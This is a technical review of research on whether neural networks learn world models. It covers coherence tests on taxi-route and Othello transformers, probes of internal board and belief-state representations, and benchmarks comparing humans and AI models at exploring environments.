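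Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" route to general agents, meaning that any agent trained to be general must learn a world model. This is correct for the agents in their theorem, since anyone could compute the model from the policy. But as they acknowledge, the theorem does not show that the agent stores the model in one place or uses it to plan. In principle, the agent could be an enormous table that lists an action for every goal and history. The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so no real machine could hold the table for long goals, and a compact set of rules is a more plausible way to choose well. This is a good practical reason to expect some structure inside the network, but the theorem does not prove it. Finding the structure requires examining the network with probes and other tools.

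Brooks also has a reply that the theorem does not refute. In the proof, the agent must choose a side before its first attempt. If it could try the motors a hundred times and then choose, it could do well without knowing anything about them beforehand. It would either build its model during the task or observe what happens instead of predicting it. The theorem therefore applies to agents that must get things right the first time in an environment they already know. A robot whose mistakes do little harm can rely on observation and trial and error.

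The extracted model is not necessarily readable either. The procedure needs a list of the environment's states before it starts, and it returns an estimated probability for each combination of state, action and next state. That means 2,000 estimates for the small test environment and about 5.5 trillion for a world of 20 yes-or-no facts and five actions, each of which would take many queries. The probabilities of an action's possible results may also not add up to 1, because the procedure estimates each one separately. If an action has five equally likely results, then with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0$ the bound allows an error of nearly 0.06 in each estimate, so the five could add up to as much as 1.28.

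The extracted model may differ from the one the agent relies on. The extraction recovers the true rules of the environment to the extent that the agent's success depends on them. An agent that knew the rules well but planned badly might fail too many goals for the extraction to work. Richens and colleagues therefore describe a variant in which the agent only has to do well as judged by its own model, even if that model is wrong. The same queries then recover that model, including its mistakes, but the researcher has to assume from the start that the agent has one.

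## How can behaviour reveal whether a model is coherent?

Richens and colleagues infer a world model from an agent's choices between goals, but many networks have no goals. These networks receive a sequence of symbols and give probabilities for the next one, so an outside examiner can only vary the sequence and compare the probabilities. A network without any model of the world can do almost perfectly on the natural first test, which checks its predictions one step at a time.

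### Why one step is not enough

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds that can be described as a *deterministic finite automaton*. Such a world has a finite list of states and a finite alphabet of symbols. For each state and symbol, a rule either gives the next state or forbids the symbol. A network *recovers* the automaton if, after every valid history, it can generate exactly the valid continuations. Networks give every symbol some probability, so in practice "can generate" means that each symbol in the continuation has a probability above some threshold, such as 1%.

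Vafa and colleagues proved that a network recovers the automaton if and only if it allows exactly the right next symbols after every valid history. Allowing the right symbols after almost every history is much weaker evidence of recovery. In their example, two players drop disks into the seven columns of a Connect Four board until it is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 makes a mistake only when some column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, its predictions are valid in more than 99% of positions, even though it uses no information about the board.

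The corridor has the same problem. Suppose the agent starts in cell 1, and a network receives the agent's moves and sensor readings as one string. "Right" takes the agent to cell 2, and "right, right" takes it to cell 3. The next symbol can be either move in both cases, since the agent is free to push against a wall, so it can't show whether the network distinguishes the two cells. The examiner has to look one symbol further, because after a move left, the sensor reads "open" only if the agent was in cell 3.

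The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that such a continuation exists. For any two states in an automaton without redundant states, at least one continuation is valid from one and invalid from the other, though it may be long. The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* of one state against another is the set of continuations that are valid from the first state and become invalid from the second only at the last symbol. For cell 3 against cell 2, it contains only "left, open". Moving right produces "wall" from either cell and leaves the agent in cell 3, so nothing afterwards can distinguish the two histories. The continuations on the boundary work like the tests in a predictive state representation, except that each is only classed as possible or impossible, not assigned a probability.

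### Compression and distinction

The *compression test* takes two histories that end in the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction test* takes two histories that end in different states and compares the true boundary $B$ with the boundary $\hat B$ that the network's answers imply. Let $D$ be the set of all continuations that are valid after the first history but not the second, and $\hat D$ the set that the network allows after the first but not the second. Then

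$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap \hat D|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D|}{|\hat B|}.$$

Recall is the share of real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. In the compression test there are no real differences, so the network scores 1 if it produces none and 0 otherwise.

Two faulty models of the corridor show why both tests are necessary. The first calculates the agent's position by adding moves right and subtracting moves left, ignoring the fact that walls stop the agent. After "right, right" it places the agent in cell 3 and correctly predicts "open" after a move left. After "right, right, right" it places the agent in a non-existent cell 4 and predicts "wall" after a move left. Both histories actually end in cell 3, so the model's different predictions mean it fails the compression test. Yet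 it correctly distinguishes "right" from "right, right", and all its predictions are correct on routes where the agent never pushes against a wall.

The other model uses only the latest reading. It passes the compression test because "right, right" and "right, right, right" both end with "wall". In the comparison of cell 3 with cell 2, the model reproduces the one real difference, "left, open", but adds a false one, "right, open", because it treats cell 1 as possible after any "wall". Its recall is therefore 1 and its precision 1/2. It does not distinguish cell 3 from cell 1, so its recall for that pair is 0.

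Nobody can try every continuation on a large network, so for the compression test, Vafa and colleagues used a sample. For each pair of histories, they had the network generate 30 continuations of one history and checked whether it also gave each symbol in them a probability above 1% after the other history. If any symbol failed, the pair scored 0.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues turned the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan into routes on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a string that gave the origin, the destination and a list of directions such as "east" or "north". They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. One learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes on maps whose street lengths they had randomly altered to imitate traffic,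 and a third from random walks. The training sets ranged from 120 million symbols for the shortest routes to 4.7 billion for the random walks.

Between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid for pairs of origin and destination not seen in training, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest paths were the shortest possible. A linear probe could usually identify the current intersection from the networks' internal activity.

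| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network would have scored 1.00 on compression if the test had covered only the next turn. When the test covered longer continuations, the network treated two routes to the same place as different in half the cases.

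The distinction scores of the first two networks may understate how well they represent the streets. The automaton accepts any legal route to the destination, however roundabout, but a network trained only on efficient routes can be right to give a wasteful turn a probability below 1%. It could represent every street correctly and still score badly on this test. This doesn't explain the compression scores, because the best way from an intersection to a destination doesn't depend on how the taxi got there. It also doesn't explain what happened when Vafa and colleagues forced the networks off the routes they would have generated.

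In that experiment, each turn a network proposed had a fixed chance of being replaced by another random legal turn. Without these detours, the shortest-path network completed 99% of its routes legally. This fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%. The random-walk network still completed 97% of its routes when half of its turns were replaced, and 74% when three quarters were. Its training data included taxis in many unusual places, whereas the shortest-path network resembles the corridor model whose training data included no encounters with a wall.

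Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each network seemed to be using. Their algorithm started with the real intersections and added real streets wherever a generated route allowed it. It added a nonexistent street only when a route contained an impossible turn. Even for the random-walk network, the map included streets that ran in a different direction from their labels, and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors by a model with the right map would not explain the network's mistakes.

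I expect a driver with such a map would get lost more often than the random-walk network did, so the network's compression score of 0.50 probably makes it look worse than it is. A pair of histories fails if a single turn in 30 continuations gets a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other. This difference is a real inconsistency, but it will rarely affect the route the network chooses.

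### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also ran these tests on two transformers that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, one from championship games and the other from randomly generated (synthetic) games. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests, but the championship network failed these and the synthetic one passed. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, compared with 0.98 and 1.00 for the synthetic one. With 10% of the moves replaced by other legal ones, the championship network finished only 5% of its games without an illegal move, while the synthetic one finished 97%. So a transformer can pass these tests, and the variety of its training data seems to matter a good deal, since expert games, like efficient taxi routes, leave out most of what the rules allow.

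In a third experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave existing language models statements about where three people sit in a row of three seats, such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements determined the whole arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, because it often judged a further statement possible after one set of statements and impossible after another set that allowed the same arrangements. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score of the eight models, 0.53, and no model's distinction recall exceeded 0.57.

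These language models date from 2023 and 2024, and Vafa and colleagues trained the taxi networks for the experiment, using only routes. The results therefore don't describe today's leading models, but they show that a model can predict almost perfectly, and even be probed successfully, and still be incoherent.

### What a network assumes when it learns something new

People use a world model to draw conclusions from very little evidence. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a test called the *inductive bias probe*. The examiner makes up a new task whose answer depends only on the state, trains the network briefly on a few examples, and looks at how it answers for other inputs. The examiner then repeats this with a fresh copy of the network and a different made-up task.

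In the corridor, an examiner might assign the label 0 to cells 1 and 2, and the label 1 to cell 3. A network that has learned the label of "right, right" should give "right, right, right" the same label, whatever the task. Histories that end in different cells should get different labels in some of the tasks. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the label that the network gives to history $x$ after training on examples $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state in which $x$ ends, the two scores are

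$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big),$$

which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect result. R-IB measures whether the network respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them. They play the same roles as compression and distinction.

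One of the test worlds closely resembled the corridor. It was a line of up to five positions, in which the agent can move left, move right or stay, but can't move past either end. Every network's highest-ranked next move was legal 100% of the time. With five positions, though, a transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

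Networks were more likely to confuse two states if the same moves were legal in both, as they are in all the middle positions of the line. In Othello, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, and its boards often had some pieces wrong but still gave the correct legal moves. Such errors are to be expected from training on next moves alone, although a network that predicted perfectly over longer stretches would have to distinguish such states.

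A network that scores low on the probe can still have learned something useful. After training on Othello moves, a transformer could learn to identify which colour had more pieces on the board with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without that training. Across the different types of network, higher probe scores went with better results on such tasks.

### Planets without gravity

The best-known experiment with the probe concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to continue them. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained them with a force that depends on the masses $m_1$ and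 $m_2$ and the distance $r$:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation by training it further on examples of the true force and having it predict the rest. They then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and did not include distance. When the predictions came from a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

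That comparison favours the simple method, because an orbit reveals almost nothing about the mass of a light planet. A planet twice as heavy would follow nearly the same path under twice the force. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled moments from each test orbit in the training data. The masses don't change along an orbit, so the network only had to work out the effect of distance, but it still failed.

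They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of 2025. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Ten values are plenty if one tries an inverse-square law, but most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and the models received no further training, so it is much weaker evidence than the main experiment.

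### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol instead of a numerical coordinate, so neighbouring intervals had no more in common at the start of training than distant ones. The network had to learn the geometry of space from the data, and learned it only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read coordinates from the network's codes for the intervals, a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. Because the network couldn't measure distance accurately, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

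Liu and colleagues made three changes:

- They supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers. Using far fewer intervals also improved the network's map of space.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors in continuous predictions built up until planets fell into the sun or flew off.
- They let the network see only the last two positions.

The first two changes produced good predictions but not Newton's law. With 100 past positions as input, the network's activity encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, it encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

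Two positions are enough for Newton because, over a short time step $\Delta t$, the next position is roughly

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration that the force causes. They are too few to fit an ellipse directly. But the equation also weakens the evidence. It makes the acceleration roughly a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output, so a network that predicts well from two positions will have something close to the force within easy reach of a linear probe. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the inductive bias probe, which would have shown whether the network could use the force in a new task.

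Their world was also simpler, with the same solar mass and time step throughout. If the sun's mass varied, as it did in the original experiment, two positions would no longer be enough, because the mass can be inferred only from how the velocity changes, and measuring that takes at least three positions.

The reply shows that the original failure was not a general limit of transformers, but it doesn't show that better prediction leads to Newton's law. The ellipse-fitting network predicted more accurately over long stretches because many past positions help to average out noise, so training for accuracy alone would favour it. Liu and colleagues got the force by imposing a restriction they knew to be true of Newtonian mechanics.

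For a single planet around a fixed sun, the ellipse and the planet's place on it are also a good state, because they determine everything that will happen. If a passing star disturbed the planet, the old ellipse would be wrong, but the law of force would still hold. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that uses Newton's law would do better in such unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

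### Exploring first, answering later

In all these tests, the network learns from data that someone else collected, and is compared with a world that the examiner has already specified. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, in which the agent collects its own data. The agent first explores an environment with no goal or reward, and can reset it any number of times. It then faces a task in the same environment or an altered version. WorldTest scores only behaviour, so people and AI systems can take the same test.

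AutumnBench applies the method to 43 small grid worlds, some with simulated plants or sandcastles and others closer to Atari games. Each world comes with three tasks, 129 in all:

- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture hidden and chooses the correct content of the last frame from six options.
- In *change detection*, one of the rules changes partway through, and the agent has to report when. In the corridor, the right-hand wall might move one cell further away, which the agent could notice only by walking into it.
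- In *planning*, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models from 2025. The human score was 90.2%, while the models' scores ranged from 15.7% (Qwen3-235B) to 27.5% (o3). Claude Opus 4.6, which they added in 2026, scored 39.9%. It scored higher than o3 in planning (56% against 33%) and masked frames (44% against 28%), but lower in change detection (20% against 22%).

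Twenty people attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human score, to filter out participants who made little effort. On a task with only right and wrong answers, about five successes out of 20 are enough for full marks. Each model had a single attempt. The scores therefore overstate the gap between a typical person and the models, though nobody can tell from them by how much.

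The records of the exploration phase help explain what went wrong. About an eighth of people's distinct actions were resets and another eighth were waiting, while the two together made up less than 7% for each of the five original models. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would to test the effect of a single change. The models did this much less. They also tended to stick to the rules they had inferred during exploration when later observations contradicted them.

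Opus 4.6 is no longer a leading model, and newer models have improved quickly on a similar challenge. Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments, from 7.8% to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Physics in video

Video models are harder to examine because no automaton lists the valid continuations of a scene. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveys 34 benchmarks that score prediction or generation without any action. Some, such as Physion, test whether a model can predict a physical outcome from visual input. Others use questions about a video or ratings of the videos that a model generates. Rating a finished video has the same weakness as the next-step test, because every frame can look right while the events make no sense.

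The experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which the camera turns away from an event and then back, come closer to a distinction test. Suppose a cat is about to jump onto a bed in one scene and is asleep on the floor in another. The two scenes look the same while the camera points at the wall, so only a model that keeps track of the unseen cat can show the right ending for each. The models tended to resume the event from where it was when the camera turned away.

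### What behaviour leaves open

A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If a network allows different continuations after two histories that end in the same state, its behaviour is inconsistent, however it works internally. Passing shows only that the network is consistent on the histories and continuations tested. A finite list of tests could establish whether a machine known to have few internal states is always consistent, but a large network has far too many possible states for anyone to complete such a list.

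The examiner also needs a candidate world to test the network against. A network that fails the test for Newton's law may still have a coherent model that nobody thought to test for, such as Kepler's ellipses. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future work look for ways to reconstruct a network's own model automatically.

A failed test does not show why the model failed. Warrier and colleagues gave one program the true rules of every AutumnBench world, but it used them badly and still scored well below the human figure on all three types of task. In the random-walk taxi network, a probe could find the right intersection 99% of the time, yet the network failed half of the compression tests. Its later layers may have made little use of the intersection, or they may have mixed it with irrelevant details of the route. Either problem would produce the same inconsistent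 answers, so only an experiment that changes the network's internal activity could tell them apart.

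## What has been found inside trained networks?

An experiment on a network's internal activity usually has three steps. The researcher first trains a probe to predict a fact from the activity, such as which cell of the corridor the agent is in. The researcher then compares the probe with controls, usually the same kind of probe applied to the raw input or to an untrained network of the same design. Finally, the researcher changes the activity so that the probe's prediction changes, and checks whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

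The controls are necessary because an untrained network's random weights jumble the input but preserve much of its information, and a probe can often recover some of it. The last step is necessary because a network's activity has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so, as Li and colleagues point out, some linear map may well pick out a feature of the world that the later layers never use.

### The board inside an Othello network

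Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc flips every line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs, so a disc may change colour many times. The list of moves shows directly which squares are occupied, but working out who owns each one takes some computation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million randomly generated Othello games. It saw only lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when the researchers left every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, out of the training data.

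They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives each probe's lowest error rate across layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. The more powerful probe did much better, but only on the trained networks, which suggests that it was reading the board state from the networks rather than computing it itself.

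To intervene, the researchers adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Across 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

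The linear probe had failed because it was trained to predict the wrong variable, each disc's colour. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead trained it to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and its accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. If black is 1 and white is −1, both for discs and for whose turn it is, then a disc's colour is its ownership (1 for "mine", −1 for "yours") times the turn. A linear probe can't compute this product, just as no linear formula could recover the corridor's cell number from the last move and reading. Intervening also became simpler, because adding the "mine" direction to the network's activity was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per position against 2.72 without the intervention.

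A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researcher looked for the wrong property. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) discusses a more extreme case, Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. Someone could track every domino and still not see why a particular one never falls when the input is 641. The explanation is that 641 is prime, and a probe for the dominoes' positions would not reveal that.

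### One rule or many?

Finding the board in the network's activity does not show how the network computes it. A person would update the board after every move. As Nanda and colleagues note, a transformer with eight layers has too few successive steps to do this for a game of up to 60 moves. It has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves at once.

It seems to do so partly with rules that each cover a few squares. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if the opponent has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This is often right, because the new disc may have trapped the discs beside it. But if B4 already belonged to the opponent and C4 did not, the move traps nothing in that row, so the neuron mislabels C4 and other neurons have to correct it.

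Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the game. In the layer where this worked best, the trees accounted for over 70% of the variation in 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing the rule-like neurons with their trees hardly affected the network's accuracy, while removing those neurons reduced it sharply.

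Singh and colleagues also removed only the neurons that detect one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. On squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do what their trees describe, but the effect was usually partial, so the network must have other ways of finding the same move. They also mention work on circuits that track changes of ownership over time and do not follow such rules.

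The network doesn't always need the full board to find legal moves either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often computed the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Changing its internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, so it was probably combining the board with shortcuts.

The Othello results support both those who see a world model in the network and those who see a "bag of heuristics". The network learned the state of the board from moves alone, represents it linearly and uses it. But it computes that state with many local rules, where a programmer would write one rule for the entire board. Othello is therefore strong evidence that a network can represent the state of its world, but poor evidence that it contains a compact rule for how the state changes. The state is also imperfect, since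 a probe that is right about each square 99.6% of the time gets all 64 squares right only 77% of the time if its errors are independent.

### Replications with other models and other rules

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, the models predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to 3–6% when they produced two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard also learned linear maps from one model's activity to another's without using data on which positions corresponded, and some of these maps were 99% accurate. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than the results of probing. But they compared the models' final layers, which prepare the next move, so the match may partly reflect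 similar predictions about which moves are legal.

A network can also learn two games whose rules conflict. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on ordinary Othello mixed with a variant in which only the outermost discs of a trapped line flip. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Directions that a probe had learned for one game could change the network's representation of the board in the other almost as effectively as directions learned for that game, so the networks had not built two separate models.

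A small circuit in the middle layers handled conflicts between the two games. When a sequence fitted both games, 48% of the probability the network assigned to moves legal in only one game went to those legal in ordinary Othello. Changing the circuit's activity could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%. The network also encoded how likely each game was, as an agent might encode how likely its corridor is to have three cells or four.

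This sharing had limits. When Chawla and colleagues used a variant so different that hardly any long sequences fit both games, the network settled on ordinary Othello early. On those few sequences, a probe for the variant's board got about 67% of squares right, compared with 99% for the ordinary board.

### A good map and a lost taxi

Vafa and colleagues' taxi network posed the opposite problem from Othello. A probe could find the current intersection, but the network's behaviour suggested that its map was incoherent. In 2025, Quanta Magazine cited the network as an example of an AI system that relies on a patchwork of conflicting guesses.

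Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the network trained on random walks in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026). For each intersection, they averaged the network's activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average. The resulting directions identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used these directions, they chose 200 scenes in which the taxi was one move from its destination. They subtracted the direction for the taxi's true position from the network's activity and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of scenes, the network chose the move that would have been right from that other intersection. It never did so without the change, and did so in 8% of scenes when they used the directions of random intersections.

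The network also represented the streets. The researchers inserted an intersection's direction, gave the network a move and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. This is evidence of a transition function, which the Othello probes did not test for.

The failures came from superposition. The network has directions for about 4,500 intersections, but 90% of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions, so they overlap. On long rides that are still far from the destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the true intersection weakens and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so many of these mistakes don't immediately cause an illegal turn, but others do.

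This explains much of the network's poor score on the compression test, which checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network represented the right intersection at the end of both routes. The representation became wrong later in the failed pairs, during the continuation. Strengthening the correct direction after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, still far from 1.

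The patchwork description may still fit the taxi networks trained on efficient routes, the ones that a few detours disrupted badly. In two of these, the same method identified only 13% and 17% of intersections with 90% accuracy. Vafa and colleagues' probes were right over 90% of the time on such networks, but that figure is an average over routes, which gives busy intersections more weight than quiet ones.

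### The fractal of belief states

In Othello and the taxi world, the moves determine the state exactly. An agent that can't see the state needs a belief state. Computational mechanics, the theory behind causal states, predicts what a network's belief states should look like. Shai and colleagues tested this prediction with a source that has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step, the source stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

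An observer who knows these rules can update a belief after each letter, using the same two steps as the agent in the corridor.

| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| A, C | 0.355 | 0.052 | 0.593 |

Each belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner stands for certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point in the triangle into a smaller triangle near corner A, and B and C do the same for their corners. The three possible next letters turn each of these triangles into three even smaller copies, and so on. After many letters, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

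Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 dimensions, to predict the next letter. They then used linear regression to find the map from its activity $a$ to the correct belief $b$,

$$b \approx Wa + c,$$

and plotted the results in the triangle. The fractal appeared.

The researchers ran several controls to check whether a linear map from 64 dimensions to a triangle was flexible enough to draw the fractal regardless of what the network had learned. The fractal became clear only gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs, so that each activity pattern had the wrong target, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

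The result is less surprising than it looks. With these numbers, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state A. The three next-letter probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, and a network that encoded only its next-letter predictions could show it.

For this reason, a second experiment matters more. Its source emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states closely ($R^2 = 0.95$) and distances between next-bit predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). No single layer contained the whole pattern, but all the layers together did.

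Training a network to predict the next symbol can teach it to keep information that the next symbol doesn't depend on, because later symbols may depend on it and training penalises mistakes there too. A network that passes along only a summary of the past must keep all such information in that summary. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can look back at the earlier symbols and compute the information when it needs it. Shai and colleagues therefore treat the argument as a reason to expect belief states in transformers rather than a proof. The representation also doesn't have to be linear. A transformer built by hand solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

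Shai and colleagues established that the beliefs are present but not that the network uses them, because they did not change the activity to see whether the network's predictions changed accordingly. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a stricter test for states that researchers claim to have found in a transformer. The states must predict transitions in new data, and changing them must have the right effect. It also adds an untrained transformer as a control.

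Full belief states can't scale to large worlds. Ten separate corridors have $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ joint states, so a full belief state needs 59,048 numbers. If the corridors don't affect each other and each has its own sensor, ten belief states with two free numbers each contain the same information. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* that networks divide up their representations in this way. The Othello network, for example, represents the $3^{64}$ ways to fill the board with black, white and empty squares using three directions for each square, 192 in all. Such a division loses information when the parts are correlated, for example if two corridors share a door and the agent doesn't know whether it is open.

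### Places and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that linear probes could predict the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activations of Llama 2 models. Nobody had trained these models on maps, so the result attracted a lot of attention as evidence of a world model.

Li and colleagues raise the main objection, which is that counts of neighbouring words already contain a rough map. They point to GloVe, a method that turns such counts into a vector for each word. In the GloVe paper, a simple linear compression of the counts did almost as well. It matters that a few directions are enough, because raw counts have so many dimensions that a linear map could fit almost any modest set of facts about the words, including false ones. A probe therefore has to be tested on places it has not seen.

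The models could still have a map despite this objection. The counts summarise an enormous amount of text, while a model processes only one passage at a time, so its weights must at least encode the same regularities. In the taxi network, by comparison, a linear probe could predict the latitude and longitude of intersections it had not been trained on ($R^2 = 0.988$), and did much worse on an untrained network. But Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the network uses these coordinates.

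### Same picture, different structure

Two networks can produce the same output with very different internal structure. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) studies this in small networks that each draw a single picture by computing a pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Others learned to copy those pictures through gradient descent, the usual training method.

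In the Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing a single connection could open the mouth or close an eye. Similar changes to the trained copy distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to parts of a face. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation *fractured* because the network computes separately things that could share one computation, such as the two sides of a symmetrical face. They also call it *entangled* because parts that should be independent affect each other. According to their *fractured entangled representation hypothesis*, large models may have the same problem, which could make it harder for them to generalise and to keep learning.

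One objection is that a network trained to copy one picture has no reason to find reusable parts, while a language model sees the same concepts in many combinations. The evidence from larger networks is mixed. The Othello network has a rule for A4 that it can't apply elsewhere on the board, which is a clear case of fracture. But Chawla and colleagues' networks shared one representation of the board between two games. Even when the second game used scrambled names for the squares, the representations for the two games were almost identical after a rotation. Many neurons in language models respond to unrelated inputs, which fits the hypothesis. However, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts to the output at once, which is some evidence against entanglement. It is much weaker evidence against fracture, because many separate neurons could each hold a piece of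 the same concept.

### From toy networks to large models

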